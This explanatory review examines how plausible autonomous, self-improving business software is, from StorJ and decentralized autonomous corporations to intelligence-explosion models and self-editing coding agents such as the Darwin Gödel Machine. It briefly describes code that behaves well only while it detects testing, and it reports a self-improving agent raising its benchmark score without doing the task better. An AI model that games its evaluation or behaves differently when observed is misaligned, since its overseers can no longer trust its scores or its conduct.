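# Software that rewrites itself, changes its business model and enters new industries: how plausible and how far off

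## What the claim says and where it came from

Since 2011, programmers and legal scholars have described computer programs that would run a business with nobody in charge. Such a program would earn its own money, pay its own bills, improve its own code, change what it sells when the market changes, and enter industries its makers never had in mind. The idea arose among users of Bitcoin, a digital currency that appeared in 2009, because Bitcoin let a program hold and spend money without a bank account. Writers have called these programs "agents", "decentralized autonomous corporations" and, in law, "algorithmic entities".

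The people who first worked out the idea expected a program to manage money, rent computers and copy itself, with human contractors writing the new code. Most of the early designs did not include the stronger claim that the program would do its own inventing.

### StorJ, a program that buys its improvements

The first detailed design came from the programmer Gregory Maxwell, whose *StorJ* (2011) described a file-storage service that no one would need to operate. A customer sends enough bitcoin to cover a day of storage and one download, then uploads a file. The program deducts the cost of each further day and each byte transferred from the customer's balance. Once the balance falls below zero, the program blocks downloads, and it eventually deletes the file if nobody tops up the balance.

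The program uses its income to rent its server, through the ordering interfaces that hosting firms already offered to other software. Each copy sets its prices based on its own operating costs, so some copies undercut others. A copy with money to spare rents space at another hosting firm and starts a new copy there. If the new copy also makes money, it can do the same.

The difficulty is growth into unfamiliar territory. Maxwell's program cannot work out for itself how to sign up with a new hosting firm or how to survive there, for want, as Maxwell put it, of "sufficiently powerful AI". So it buys the knowledge. It publishes a request for proposals, and a person answers with a script containing the necessary steps, along with enough money to pay for the new copy and something on top. The program has no means of telling a good proposal from a bad one. Instead, the terms of the deal make cheating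 unprofitable:

- The parent copy spends only the minimum needed to start the child, then runs a series of tests on it.
- If the child passes, the parent sends it customers, at first through the parent's own server so that it can monitor the results.
- The child pays the parent a share of its profits. If it stops paying, or customers complain, the parent shuts it down and keeps the money.
- Once the child has a good enough record, the parent repays the investor with interest and hands the child control of itself.

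New application code arrives the same way. When the parent makes a child, it can accept altered code, test it in a simulation, and deny it access to some parts, such as the accounting. Maxwell warned that malicious code might detect the simulation and behave well until it ended. The parent would therefore take longer to give customers to an altered child than to an exact copy. The program could also buy web page designs from freelancers and run an A/B test, showing different versions to different visitors and comparing the results. Useful changes would accumulate over many generations, "without any true ability for an instance to directly improve itself".

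Maxwell designed a system of selection in which people come up with every new idea and the program provides the money, runs the trials and does the copying. Maxwell also chose the program's business, file storage. A new version of the code could in principle do something else, but nothing in the design makes the program look for opportunities outside file storage.

### From Bitcoin agents to algorithmic entities

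Maxwell's essay grew out of a 2011 forum discussion that a user called julz had started. The Bitcoin Wiki's *Agent* later turned that discussion into a general recipe and kept the division of labour, in which new code "must be written by people". It added some protection against fraud, since a simple program is easy to cheat and cannot go to court. A human mediator holds the programmer's fee and releases it only if the new version does better in an A/B test, for example one that shows a redesigned page to one user in ten. The new code runs in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment with no access to the agent's money, until enough long-standing customers have reviewed and signed it, so people still decide which changes become permanent.

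Mike Hearn, a Bitcoin developer and former Google engineer, took the idea to a wider audience in a talk in August 2013. His best-known example, described in the BBC's *Could driverless cars own themselves?*, is a driverless taxi that owns itself. The taxi pays for its own fuel, insurance and repairs. It hires human programmers to improve its software, tries the new version on half of its pick-ups, and compares the results with the other half before keeping the change. Taxis with surplus earnings pool them to order another car from a factory, and the new car pays them back out of its fares. A taxi without enough customers can drive to another city to look for work, or go bankrupt and be salvaged. Hearn presented this as a thought experiment. David Bailey, who studies the car industry at Aston Business School, told the BBC that he could not see it happening, because firms with large fleets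 buy and produce more cheaply and would out-compete single cars that own themselves. His objection applies to any small business that a program might run, however clever the software is.

In the same year Vitalik Buterin, who later co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, published a three-part series on what he called decentralized autonomous corporations. Since the industrial revolution, machines had replaced many manual workers but left company management untouched. In *Bootstrapping A Decentralized Autonomous Corporation*, Buterin (2013) asked whether one could instead write a company's mission into code, remove the managers, and pay people for the jobs that still needed them. He treated Bitcoin as an early prototype but acknowledged that it can change almost nothing about how it works. He thought complex thinking was best left to outside contractors.

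*Bootstrapping An Autonomous Decentralized Corporation, Part 2* (Buterin, 2013) deals with change directly. A program can easily use an online service that its makers told it about, but discovering a new service, coping when an old one changes or disappears, and revising its own source code are much harder. Buterin saw one answer, which was to rely on humans, but he found it awkward because the work a program most needs from people is hard to measure. It can safely pay them for work that it can measure, such as building the fastest possible machine for a given calculation, but there is no obvious formula for the value of discovering a useful new service. Maxwell and Hearn face the same problem, because an A/B test can rank two versions of a web page but is little help in deciding whether the company should be in that business.

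In *Bootstrapping a Decentralized Autonomous Corporation, Part 3* (2013), Buterin also considered which industries might suit such corporations. He suggested natural monopolies, services that break the law, and services that a decentralized network can provide more efficiently. Here too a person chose the industry, and his worked example, a company issuing proofs of identity, turned out to need "heavy support from humans".

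Popular accounts went further. Gizmodo's *How Much Longer Before Companies Start To Run Themselves?* said that self-running companies could develop new products and open up entirely new markets. But it described their business rules as ones the program cannot alter, and treated a self-modifying company as a danger that unscrupulous developers might create. In *The Automatic Corporation*, the software engineer Vivek Haldar imagined a company made of software that monitors how its products sell and adjusts them accordingly. He thought most of the steps could already be automated if the product was a web application.

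Legal scholars then asked what such a program could own and sign. *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (Bayern, 2014) gives the example of software that runs a network of vending machines. The software hires someone to install and refill the machines, checks that the work is done, and pays them. Bayern, and later the UCLA law professor Lynn LoPucki, argued that a program could also legally control a company.

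LoPucki (2018) argued in *Algorithmic Entities* that a simple program on a computer costing a few hundred dollars might run the vending business, support itself within months and carry on for years, but only until circumstances changed, because it could not adapt. A program able to run a complex business and adjust to change would cost far more. LoPucki's benchmark was IBM's Watson, which won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* and had cost an estimated $900 million to $1.8 billion to develop. A modified copy would have needed a supercomputer priced at $500,000 to $1 million. LoPucki expected these costs to fall. The prices are now out of date, but there is still a trade-off between a cheap program that cannot adapt and an expensive one that perhaps can.

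### What changes when a program improves

When people first made this claim, no software could write useful code or read a market report. Language models, such as Claude, GPT and Gemini, can do both. They are programs that are trained on large amounts of text and produce text, code and decisions. Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, and the weights stay the same until someone trains the model again.

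By itself, a model only turns an input into an output. To run a shop, it needs other software that passes it the day's orders, stores what happened last week and carries out its instructions. This software is called the scaffold. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), a project for comparing AI systems, uses the term for prompts (the written instructions a model receives), tools and control logic. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adds memory to the list. A model with a scaffold is an agent. It can plan towards a goal and take many steps, such as creating files or acting on websites, with "little to no human oversight" (*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, 2026).

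Ren and colleagues write the agent at time *t* as a pair, *A*ₜ = (*θ*ₜ, *Σ*ₜ), where *θ* is the weights and *Σ* is the scaffold. They count a step from *A*ₜ to *A*ₜ₊₁ as self-improvement if it meets two conditions. The information behind the change must come from the agent's own activity, such as its results, its criticism of its own work or edits it proposes. The change must also last beyond the current task, so notes the agent discards after a job do not count.

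The quickest way to upgrade an agent is to let it edit its own scaffold. An agent running a shop might add an instruction never to sell below cost, or write a small tool that checks a supplier's stock. The model's weights stay fixed, and the edit is easy to undo. But Hebbar, Manawat and colleagues (2026) observe in *SIA* that scaffold edits mostly improve the engineering, such as how the agent reads its input or retries a failed step, and rarely produce specialist reasoning that the underlying model lacked.

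Retraining uses the results of the agent's work as training material to change the model's weights. Ren and colleagues describe this as slower and more expensive, but with more stable effects across many tasks. It also requires access to the weights. Anyone can download an open-weight model and retrain it, but an agent that rents a closed model over the internet can change it only as far as the seller permits.

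The third route is replacement, in which an AI company releases a better model and the agent's operator switches to it. Results may improve overnight, but the agent did nothing to cause this, so the switch falls outside Ren and colleagues' definition. In a business, replacement is easy to mistake for self-improvement because the accounts look the same either way. An agent that chose the new model itself after a trial would be selecting an improvement made by others, roughly as StorJ does when it buys code from a programmer.

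### Four tests

The claim combines several abilities, and evidence for one of them often passes for evidence for all. Four tests keep them apart:

1. The program's own changes to itself improve its results on work that played no part in selecting those changes.
2. The program changes its business model in response to evidence.
3. The program earns money in a line of business that nobody chose for it.
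4. The program covers all its costs, including the cost of running its model, with no person making the decisions.

Test 1 includes the condition about separate work because a program that tries a hundred random edits and keeps whichever scores best on a fixed set of problems will appear to have improved even if every edit was useless. This concern applies to SIA, in which Hebbar and colleagues had one AI system repeatedly revise another that sorted Chinese criminal cases into 191 possible charges. Accuracy rose from 13.5% to 50.0% through scaffold edits, and to 70.1% once the system also retrained the weights. But the 913 cases behind the reported score also supplied the feedback that guided the retraining, so although the gain on those cases is real, it is unclear how much of it would carry over to new ones.

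For test 2, a business model means what a business sells, to whom, how it delivers the product and how it charges. StorJ adjusts its prices to its costs by a rule that Maxwell set, and following that rule does not change its business model. Replacing daily charges with a subscription because customers kept leaving would be a change of business model.

To pass test 3, the software must choose the new industry itself. An agent told to open an online clothes shop has not done so, but one told only to make money has to choose. When Hearn's taxi drives to another city to find passengers, it reaches new customers but stays in the same trade. Sales to real customers are enough for this test, and test 4 covers whether those sales exceed the costs.

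A program can pass test 4 even if it uses human workers. Someone may refill the vending machines, as long as the program decides when, where and for how much. The program does not pass if a person approves each large purchase, because that person is making decisions, or if an operator pays the model's bill from another account, because that subsidises the business.

Passing one test is weak evidence that a system would pass the others. LoPucki's vending program could pass test 4 for years while selling the same drinks in the same way and never changing its code. Even if SIA's gains held up on new cases, it would still have no customers. An agent that chose an unexpected product, found buyers and lost money on every sale would pass only test 3. An agent can also change its business without changing its code. If it reads its sales figures and drops a failing product, it may be using only the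 abilities it started with. With a replacement model, a business could even pass tests 2, 3 and 4 without any self-improvement.

Some of these abilities also conflict. A fixed pricing rule costs almost nothing to apply, but an agent built on a language model costs money each time it reads a report, compares suppliers or considers a new market, whether or not the decision turns out well. The flexibility required by tests 2 and 3 therefore makes test 4 harder to pass, unless the better decisions bring in more than they cost to make.

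## What theory says about self-improving programs and about entering markets

The British mathematician I. J. Good argued in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) that a machine could keep improving itself. He imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one such activity, this machine would design better machines than people can, and those would design better ones still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He also thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build such a machine in the twentieth century (organism.earth, *All quotes from Irving John Good's*).

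The date was wrong, but the argument does not depend on it. Its main gap is the rate of improvement. A machine may well design a better successor, but if each improvement is much harder to find than the last, progress becomes very slow. The philosopher David Chalmers named the missing assumption the proportionality thesis, as Roman Yampolskiy noted in *Analysis of Types of Self-Improving Software* (2015). It holds that a gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design the next generation.

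### A machine that waits for proof

One way to keep a self-improving program from making mistakes is to allow only changes that are certain to help. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program designed this way. It starts with ordinary problem-solving code, a proof searcher and a set of axioms, which are formal statements that describe its hardware, its own code, its surroundings and the reward it should maximise over its remaining life.

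The proof searcher looks for a rewrite and a proof that making that rewrite now will bring more expected reward than leaving the code as it is. When it finds both, the machine makes the rewrite, which may replace any part of the code, including the proof searcher. The expected reward from leaving the code as it is includes the chance of finding a better rewrite later, so the machine avoids changes that help now but block a larger gain later.

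The difficulty is finding the proofs, because a program that tries every possible proof in order of size needs time that grows exponentially with the proof's size. Schmidhuber's searcher instead runs short programs that generate proofs, which finds some long proofs much faster. But Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic contains true statements that it cannot prove. The machine has to ignore every improvement whose benefit it cannot prove, or cannot prove in the time and memory it has. Yampolskiy judged the approach optimal in theory but infeasible in practice.

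The axioms are an even bigger obstacle for a business. To prove that a new checkout page will raise profit, a program needs a formal description of how shoppers behave. Schmidhuber allows the description to be a set of probability distributions, as long as the true one is among them, but nobody has such a set for shoppers. Later systems such as the Darwin Gödel Machine replace the proof with tests, so their results depend on how good the tests are.

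### Why improvement may run out

Yampolskiy distinguishes software that improves from software that also improves its ability to improve. His example of the first kind is a program that optimises other programs for speed, applied to its own code. As an illustration, the first pass might make it 20% faster and the second 3%, and after a few more passes there would be nothing left to gain. The optimiser ends up about a quarter faster but still uses the same optimisation methods.

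In theory, a truly recursive system would escape this pattern, because each version would find improvements that the previous one could not. Yampolskiy knew of no working example in 2015, and a companion paper, *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI*, collects reasons to doubt that one is possible:

- **Testing.** A change that improves a program's chess may harm its poker, and a program has no obvious way to test for abilities greater than its own.
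- **Errors.** Bugs that do no immediate harm are hard to spot. They can build up over many versions until the program misjudges its own successors.
- **Self-understanding.** As a program grows more complex, it may lose the ability to analyse itself.
- **Physics.** Computation has ultimate physical limits, although today's computers are nowhere near them.

The paper also includes a short proof that deliberate self-improvement is impossible, on the grounds that a program able to rewrite itself to solve a problem could already solve it. This ignores time and money. If a shop's program spends an hour writing a tool that cuts a stock check from a minute to a second, it has gained something even if it could always have done the check slowly. The testing and error problems are more serious, because a business changes its prices, suppliers and products all the time and rarely repeats a month under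 the same conditions.

Yampolskiy also cites the computer scientist J. Storrs Hall, who argues that an AI that earns money should spend it on better hardware and software from others, because it cannot compete with a specialist such as Intel at making them. Most business agents are in this position today, since they rent a model from a company that spends billions of dollars improving it.

### When research pays for more research

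Whether self-improvement speeds up or slows down can be reduced to one number, *r*. Eth and Davidson's *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), written for the research group Forethought, defines *r* as the number of times AI software doubles each time the total research ever done on it doubles. Software doubles when the same computers can run twice as many copies of an AI, or when the AI becomes more capable by an amount that is equally useful for research.

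If *S* is the level of software and *R* is cumulative research, then *S* = *R*^*r*. The rest follows in a few steps:

1. To double *S*, cumulative research must grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*).
2. Each doubling therefore needs 2^(1/*r*) times as much new research as the one before.
3. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers, doubling the software also doubles the research done per month.
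4. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/*r*) ÷ 2, or 2^(1/*r* − 1), times as long as the last.

The table applies this to a first doubling that takes six months.

| *r* | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth | Software after about two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 6 months | 5.3 | 4.8 | 4.2 | 32 times the start |
| 1.0 | 6 months | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 16 times |
| 0.7 | 6 months | 8.1 | 10.9 | 14.6 | 8 times |

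With *r* at 1.2, each doubling takes less time than the last, and the formula gives infinite progress after 55 months. That cannot happen, and Eth and Davidson expect *r* to fall as software nears its physical limits. A value below 1 can still bring rapid change for a while. If the first doubling took one month, an *r* of 0.7 would improve software about thirtyfold in just under a year before progress slowed substantially.

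Nobody has yet observed fully automated AI research, so estimates of *r* come from human research, by comparing how fast software became more efficient with how fast the number of researchers grew. The research institute Epoch AI found a central value of 1.4 for image recognition, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its figures for other software ran from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) puts the odds that software alone would drive accelerating progress at about 50%.

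More recent work stays close to even odds. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, report central estimates by Ho and Whitfill of 1.2 to 1.9 in three areas of AI research. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, splits *r* into returns to efficiency, which is the amount of research an AI does per unit of computing power, and returns to capability, which is the share of research tasks it can do. Both must exceed 1. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit progress. If only capability improves, the same computers have to cover more and more tasks.

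Tadepalli estimates a return of 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, where the efficiency estimate has a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52. Progress became self-sustaining in 49% of the simulations. Knowing exactly how fast efficiency is improving would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether progress becomes self-sustaining, more than all the other inputs combined. But published estimates of that rate differ by a factor of ten.

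These figures describe what would happen if AI took over the research. Today it does only part of the work, so the loop is weaker. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) uses Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. For progress to sustain itself, each extra point on the index would have to add about 15% to research effort. A rough calculation from the last two years puts the current increase below 15%. Chan and colleagues agree that the gains are still below the threshold, but think newer systems are getting close.

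### The dispute over computing power

The returns model treats research only as thinking, but AI researchers also have to run experiments on computers. If the number of computers is fixed, a million automated researchers may spend most of their time waiting to use them.

Whitfill and Wu build a formal model of this question in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). The result depends mainly on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more thinking can make up for less computing. If it is above 1, extra researchers can keep raising research output by planning better experiments, but if it is below 1, output hits a ceiling however many researchers there are. In the second case, an explosion would require ideas to become easier to find as the field advances, quickly enough that human researchers could set one off by themselves.

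Which case applies depends on whether useful experiments must grow in step with the largest models. If they must, Chan and colleagues read the limited data as ruling out a software explosion. Eth and Davidson think they need not. More efficient software reduces the computing power each experiment needs, and OpenAI predicted some properties of its GPT-4 model from test runs with less than a thousandth of the computing power. However, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* argues that a handful of inventions that help mainly at large scale may account for much of the past gain in efficiency. Small experiments would tend to miss such inventions.

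Past progress is also somewhat hard for the sceptics to explain. According to a comment on the Alignment Forum essay *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, the computing power available for experiments grew about a hundred-million-fold in 13 years, while research labour grew perhaps a thousand- to ten-thousand-fold. If computing power limited research as tightly as some versions of the model imply, researchers in 2012 should hardly have been able to make progress. But computing power grew throughout those years, so we can't tell from this record what would happen if it stopped growing.

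All of this concerns AI companies with large research clusters. An agent that runs an online shop on a rented model cannot take part, because it has neither the model's weights nor the computers needed. If *r* is above 1, better models will replace the shop's rented one sooner, but its competitors will get them sooner too.

### Why small tested changes miss new industries

A program can become much better at its work and still be in the wrong business. The organisation theorist James March gave the standard account of this problem in a 1991 article on how organisations learn. He used "exploitation" to mean getting more out of what a firm already knows, by refining a product or cutting its costs, and "exploration" to mean looking for something new, such as another product or market. The two compete for the same money and attention. Exploitation brings returns soon and fairly reliably, while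 exploration takes longer and often brings none, so a firm that learns from its results drifts towards exploitation. It does well for a time but is badly placed when its market changes.

The A/B tests in the designs of Maxwell and Hearn are a very pure form of exploitation. Computer scientists call the method hill-climbing. A walker in fog who only steps uphill will reach the top of the nearest hill, which may be a low one. Suppose StorJ, Maxwell's file-storage program, could earn more by converting video. It would need new code, different prices and customers who want video converted. Making any one of these changes without the others would lose money, so a program that tests them one at a time would reject each and keep storing files.

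Haldar recognized this objection to his own automatic corporation. He replied that a groundbreaking product at first looks just like a random new point on the map, so the corporation could spend a fixed share of its resources on random new points and climb from each. A language model can propose a hundred unrelated businesses in a minute as starting points, and it need not choose them at random, but trying them out is still expensive.

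An agent with $1,000 that spends $200 on each attempt at a new business can afford five attempts. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, the chance that all five fail is 0.95 to the fifth power, or 77%, which leaves a 23% chance of at least one success. For even odds, the agent would need 14 attempts, which would cost $2,800. To break even, each success must bring in $4,000 on average, enough to cover the cost of its own attempt and the 19 that typically fail alongside it.

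If better judgement doubles the success rate to 10%, the chance of at least one success rises from 23% to 41%. Cutting the cost of an attempt to $50 instead would allow 20 attempts and raise the chance to 64%, provided the cheaper attempts are as likely to succeed. These figures also assume that the attempts are independent. If an agent keeps proposing variations on one idea, they will tend to fail together, and in the extreme case five attempts give no better chance than one.

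Luck also makes the results hard to interpret. If a thousand identical agents each made five attempts, about 226 would succeed at least once. Someone who looked only at those 226 might conclude that they were better at business than the other 774.

### Profit as a training signal

To learn, a program needs feedback on which of its actions worked. In coding, it can run a test that shows within seconds whether the new code passes, then try again thousands of times at little cost. Chan and colleagues attribute much of the recent progress in mathematics and coding to this kind of fast, checkable feedback. They expect slower progress in fields such as biology, where real-world results are late, noisy or expensive.

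Profit has the same drawbacks. Suppose 2% of a shop's visitors buy something, and a new page would raise that to 2.5%. Sales would grow by a quarter, which is a large gain for one change. By the usual statistical standards (a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect), the shop needs about 14,000 visitors for each version of the page, or 28,000 in total, to detect the difference. With 200 visitors a day, the test takes 140 days. If advertising costs 50 cents per visitor, the test also costs $14,000. The program learns only whether the new version of that page sells more than the old one.

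A new business has even less data. At 50 cents a visitor, the $200 attempt spends all its money on 400 visitors. If one visitor in 200 would buy the product, the average result is two sales, but there is a 13% chance of none. In that case, an agent that drops every product without sales would discard one that people wanted.

Even a clear profit or loss does not show what caused it. A bad month may be due to the price, the photographs, a rival's discount or the weather, and the agent may have made hundreds of decisions that month. Short-term profit can also reward the wrong behaviour, since an agent that ignores refund requests will look more profitable this month. Code tests have loopholes too, but a programmer who finds one can tighten the test and rerun it the same afternoon.

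An agent can partly get around this by watching clicks or enquiries, which arrive sooner than sales, by learning from the records of many businesses at once, or by practising in a simulation. These substitutes give faster feedback than profit but are less closely tied to it, so an agent may learn to collect clicks from people who never buy.

### Would a firm with a person in charge win?

Even if the software becomes good at all this, a competitor could run the same software and add a person who corrects its mistakes and adapts its code. If the person steps in only when that improves a decision, the competitor's decisions will be at least as good as the autonomous firm's. Yampolskiy made a similar point about research, saying he would be surprised if humans and AI together had no advantage over AI alone. He cited chess, though chess programs have since become so strong that a human partner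 adds little.

The objection leaves out what the person costs. Someone who spends two hours a week on a business at $50 an hour costs $5,200 a year. A shop that makes $500,000 a year before that expense recovers it if the person's corrections raise those earnings by just over 1%. A shop that makes $3,000 is better off without the person, even if the software makes some foolish decisions. Full autonomy therefore looks most competitive in very small businesses. Copying the software costs little, so one owner, or one program, could run thousands of such businesses.

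But copying also helps the supervised firm. One person can look after a thousand small shops by watching their combined results and fixing faults that affect many of them. The same two hours a week then cost $5.20 per shop per year. Combining the results also makes the profit figures less noisy. The supervised firm thus gets the advantage that the economist David Bailey saw in large taxi fleets, while keeping a human in charge.

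Speed is a stronger reason for autonomy where decisions cannot wait. Haldar's example is high-frequency trading, in which software buys and sells too fast for people to follow, although people still own the firms and can change the code. An online shop that reprices its stock in a second instead of an hour may win some sales, but it still waits days for deliveries and months for evidence about a new market, so a weekly review by a person would barely delay its decisions about new markets.

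Haldar also hypothesizes that managers are the bottleneck. Companies become less productive per employee as they grow, and he attributes this to the limited information one person can take in, which software could handle better. If he is right, a firm should hand most decisions to software but would still benefit from having a person make the rare large ones, such as whether to enter a new industry. That firm would fail test 4, which allows no person to make the decisions, but it would probably earn more than a firm that passed. Full autonomy pays when even occasional supervision costs more than it saves, or when there is no longer an owner to supervise.

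## Experiments in which programs rewrite their own code

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine changes its code only after proving that the change will help. Since 2025, several research groups have built programs that change their own code first and then test whether the change helped. Most of the tests are programming tasks, because a program that gets better at programming should also get better at editing itself.

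The main example is the *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which started with a deliberately simple coding agent running on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The agent had one tool for running commands and another that could only show or overwrite a whole file. The system then ran for 80 rounds, each producing one new agent.

### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

On SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problem reports from open-source Python projects, a round goes as follows:

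1. The program picks a parent from an archive of all the working agents so far.
2. A second model, OpenAI's o1, reads the log of a task that the parent failed and proposes one general improvement.
3. The parent receives the proposal as an ordinary programming job and carries it out on its own code. The result is a child.
4. The child attempts 10 benchmark tasks. If it can still edit code, it gets 50 more, and the strongest children get another 140.
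5. The program stores the child and its score in the archive, or discards the child if it no longer runs or can no longer edit code.

Only 51% of the children on SWE-bench could still edit code.

The rule for picking parents favours agents that score well and have few children. An agent with score *a* (between 0 and 1) and *n* working children gets the weight

*w* = 1/(1 + e^(−10(*a* − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + *n*),

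and its chance of selection is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. An agent that solves half the tasks and already has nine children has a weight of 0.050. An agent that solves only a fifth of them but has no children has almost the same weight, 0.047. The program therefore keeps returning to weak versions that it has hardly tried, which protects it from the hill-climber's mistake of stopping at the nearest peak. In the SWE-bench run, the line of descent that led to the best agent twice fell below its parent's score, in rounds 4 and 56.

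The agent could rewrite any of its own code, but it could not change the benchmark, the archive or the rule for picking parent agents, which people had set. The underlying models, including Claude, were not retrained, so every gain came from changes to the agent's code.

### Where the gains came from

Zhang and colleagues also ran the system on Polyglot, a benchmark with tasks in several programming languages. OpenAI's smaller o3-mini model attempted these tasks, while Claude still did the editing. The researchers compared the full system with three restricted versions.

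| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20% | 14% |
| Full system | 50% | 38% |
| Starting agent makes every edit | 39% | 28% |
| Best agent so far is always the parent | 39.7% | 30% |
| Only the latest working agent survives | 23% | 14% |

The 50 Polyglot tasks had also guided the search. On the whole benchmark, most of which the search had not used, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Three runs on Polyglot averaged 40.7% on the 50 tasks, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

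The third row of the table is the most informative for the theory of self-improvement because the starting agent made every edit. The score on SWE-bench still rose by 19 points, compared with 30 for the full system, so about 11 points depended on improved agents making better edits, which is the recursive part of the process. Even 11 points may overstate the effect of recursion, because the full run cost about $22,000 and the restricted run about $10,000. The archive was more important than recursion. Without it, one bad edit hampered all the later ones, and the system made almost no progress.

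Most of the useful changes were practical. The agent learned to view a few lines of a file and replace a piece of text without overwriting the rest. It also began to make several attempts at a task and have a model choose the best one. Changes like these can make an agent more expensive to run, and the better agents did cost more than the starting agent. A business would have to check that the extra accuracy was worth the money.

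The improved SWE-bench scaffold also helped models not used in the search. With the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the starting agent solved 19.0% of 200 tasks and the improved one solved 59.5%. With o3-mini, the score rose from 23.0% to 33.0%. On Polyglot, the score rose only from 32.0% to 33.3% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 35.6% to 36.8% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Putting Claude 3.5 Sonnet into the unimproved Polyglot agent gave a score of 32.0%, slightly more than o3-mini reached after 80 rounds of self-editing. On SWE-bench, however, the newer Claude did no better than the old one until it had better tools. Whether a better model or a better scaffold helps more therefore depends on which one is limiting the agent.

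The gains carried over well between programming languages. An agent developed only on Python tasks did about as well in the other languages as one developed on tasks in all the languages.

Such systems sometimes raise their score without doing the task better, as happened in one test of the Darwin Gödel Machine, according to The Decoder. The SWE-bench figure also calls for caution because o1, when proposing an improvement, could see the hidden tests for the task that the parent agent had failed. Zhang and colleagues inspected the edits and found no sign of memorised answers, but results on other benchmarks are stronger evidence.

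### Choosing which agent to edit

*A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025) used a simpler rule, in which the best agent so far always makes the next edit. The agent built itself a better file editor and a tool that finds where a program defines a given name. Over 15 rounds, which cost about $7,000 in total, its score on 50 SWE-bench tasks rose from 17% to a best of 53%. The scores were noisy. From the ninth round on, they ranged from 27% to 53% and averaged 45%, which is a fairer estimate of the agent's improved performance.

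Their rule for ranking agents bases half the score on accuracy, a quarter on cost and a quarter on speed, with limits of $10 and 300 seconds per task. An agent that solves a task but uses nearly all the money and time allowed gets about 0.5, the same as one that gives up immediately and spends nothing. This is closer to what a business needs than accuracy alone, but someone still has to decide what a correct answer is worth.

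Robeyns and colleagues found little improvement on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions. In many runs the agent passed the question to o3-mini, which was already good at such questions. The researchers suspect that the reasoning steps added by the scaffold sometimes interrupted the model's own reasoning. Hebbar and colleagues likewise observed that scaffold edits mostly improve the engineering around a model.

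Another weakness of picking the best agent as the parent is that an agent's own score is a weak guide to how well its descendants will do, as Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) found in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*. Their system, which Schmidhuber helped to design, instead pools the results of an agent and all its descendants. Suppose agent A passes 5 of 10 tasks and its descendants pass 6 of 20, while agent B passes 4 of 10 and its descendants 14 of 20. A has the better score, but the pooled success rates are 37% for A and 60% for B, so the system will usually edit B.

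The Huxley-Gödel Machine also decides after each task whether to test an existing agent further or create a new one, so it wastes less money on a new agent that keeps failing. It reached 56.7% on SWE-bench and outscored both earlier systems with less computing time. Wang and colleagues then moved an agent developed with GPT-5 mini to the larger GPT-5 and tested it on a related benchmark, SWE-bench Lite, where it matched the best of the human-designed agents whose results the benchmark's organisers had checked.

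*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, August 2026) gives the editor better evidence. The earlier systems usually show it one failed attempt at one task, which may have failed for an accidental reason. The Mendel Gödel Machine can also show it the same agent's attempts at two tasks, to reveal a recurring fault, or two agents' attempts at the same task, to reveal what the better one did differently.

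This system used a small Qwen model on eight Nvidia H100 chips and raised an agent's score on 60 Polyglot tasks from 50.8% to 93.2% in about 40 hours. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, given the same number of edits and tests, reached 77.9%. Without the comparison between two agents, the new system reached only 74.6%. On SWE-bench the improvement was smaller, from 68.3% to 78.3%. The Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 73.3%, solving three fewer of the 60 tasks than the new system.

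### Hyperagents and tasks other than coding

All these systems rely on the similarity between fixing software and editing an agent. Both are programming, so practice at one should help with the other. But a shop's agent might become much better at choosing stock without becoming any better at rewriting itself.

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people had written the procedure that turns a failure into an editing instruction, and the agent could not change it. Jenny Zhang, the system's lead author, later worked on this problem at Meta. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) combines the part that does the task and the part that makes the edits into one program, which can rewrite both parts, including that procedure.

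One experiment tested an agent on two tasks at once. In the first, the agent read a research paper and predicted whether a conference had accepted it. In the second, it wrote the reward function used to train a simulated four-legged robot. It practised by writing rewards for walking forward, and in the final test it had to write a new one that would make the robot raise its body as high as possible.

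On papers it had not seen before, the hyperagent went from 0% to 71% correct, compared with 63% for an existing human-designed reviewer. The 0% is misleading because the first agent failed to give its answers in the required format. On the robot test, the score rose from 0.060 to 0.372, slightly above the 0.348 achieved with a reward that people wrote directly for the goal. The hyperagent's rewards usually made the robot jump, whereas a weaker solution only made it stand tall.

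The original Darwin Gödel Machine scored zero on both tasks. After the researchers rewrote its editing procedure by hand for each task, it scored 59% and 0.348. The hyperagent, which rewrites that procedure itself, scored higher, but the difference was not statistically significant. It therefore did the work of a human specialist, but not clearly better.

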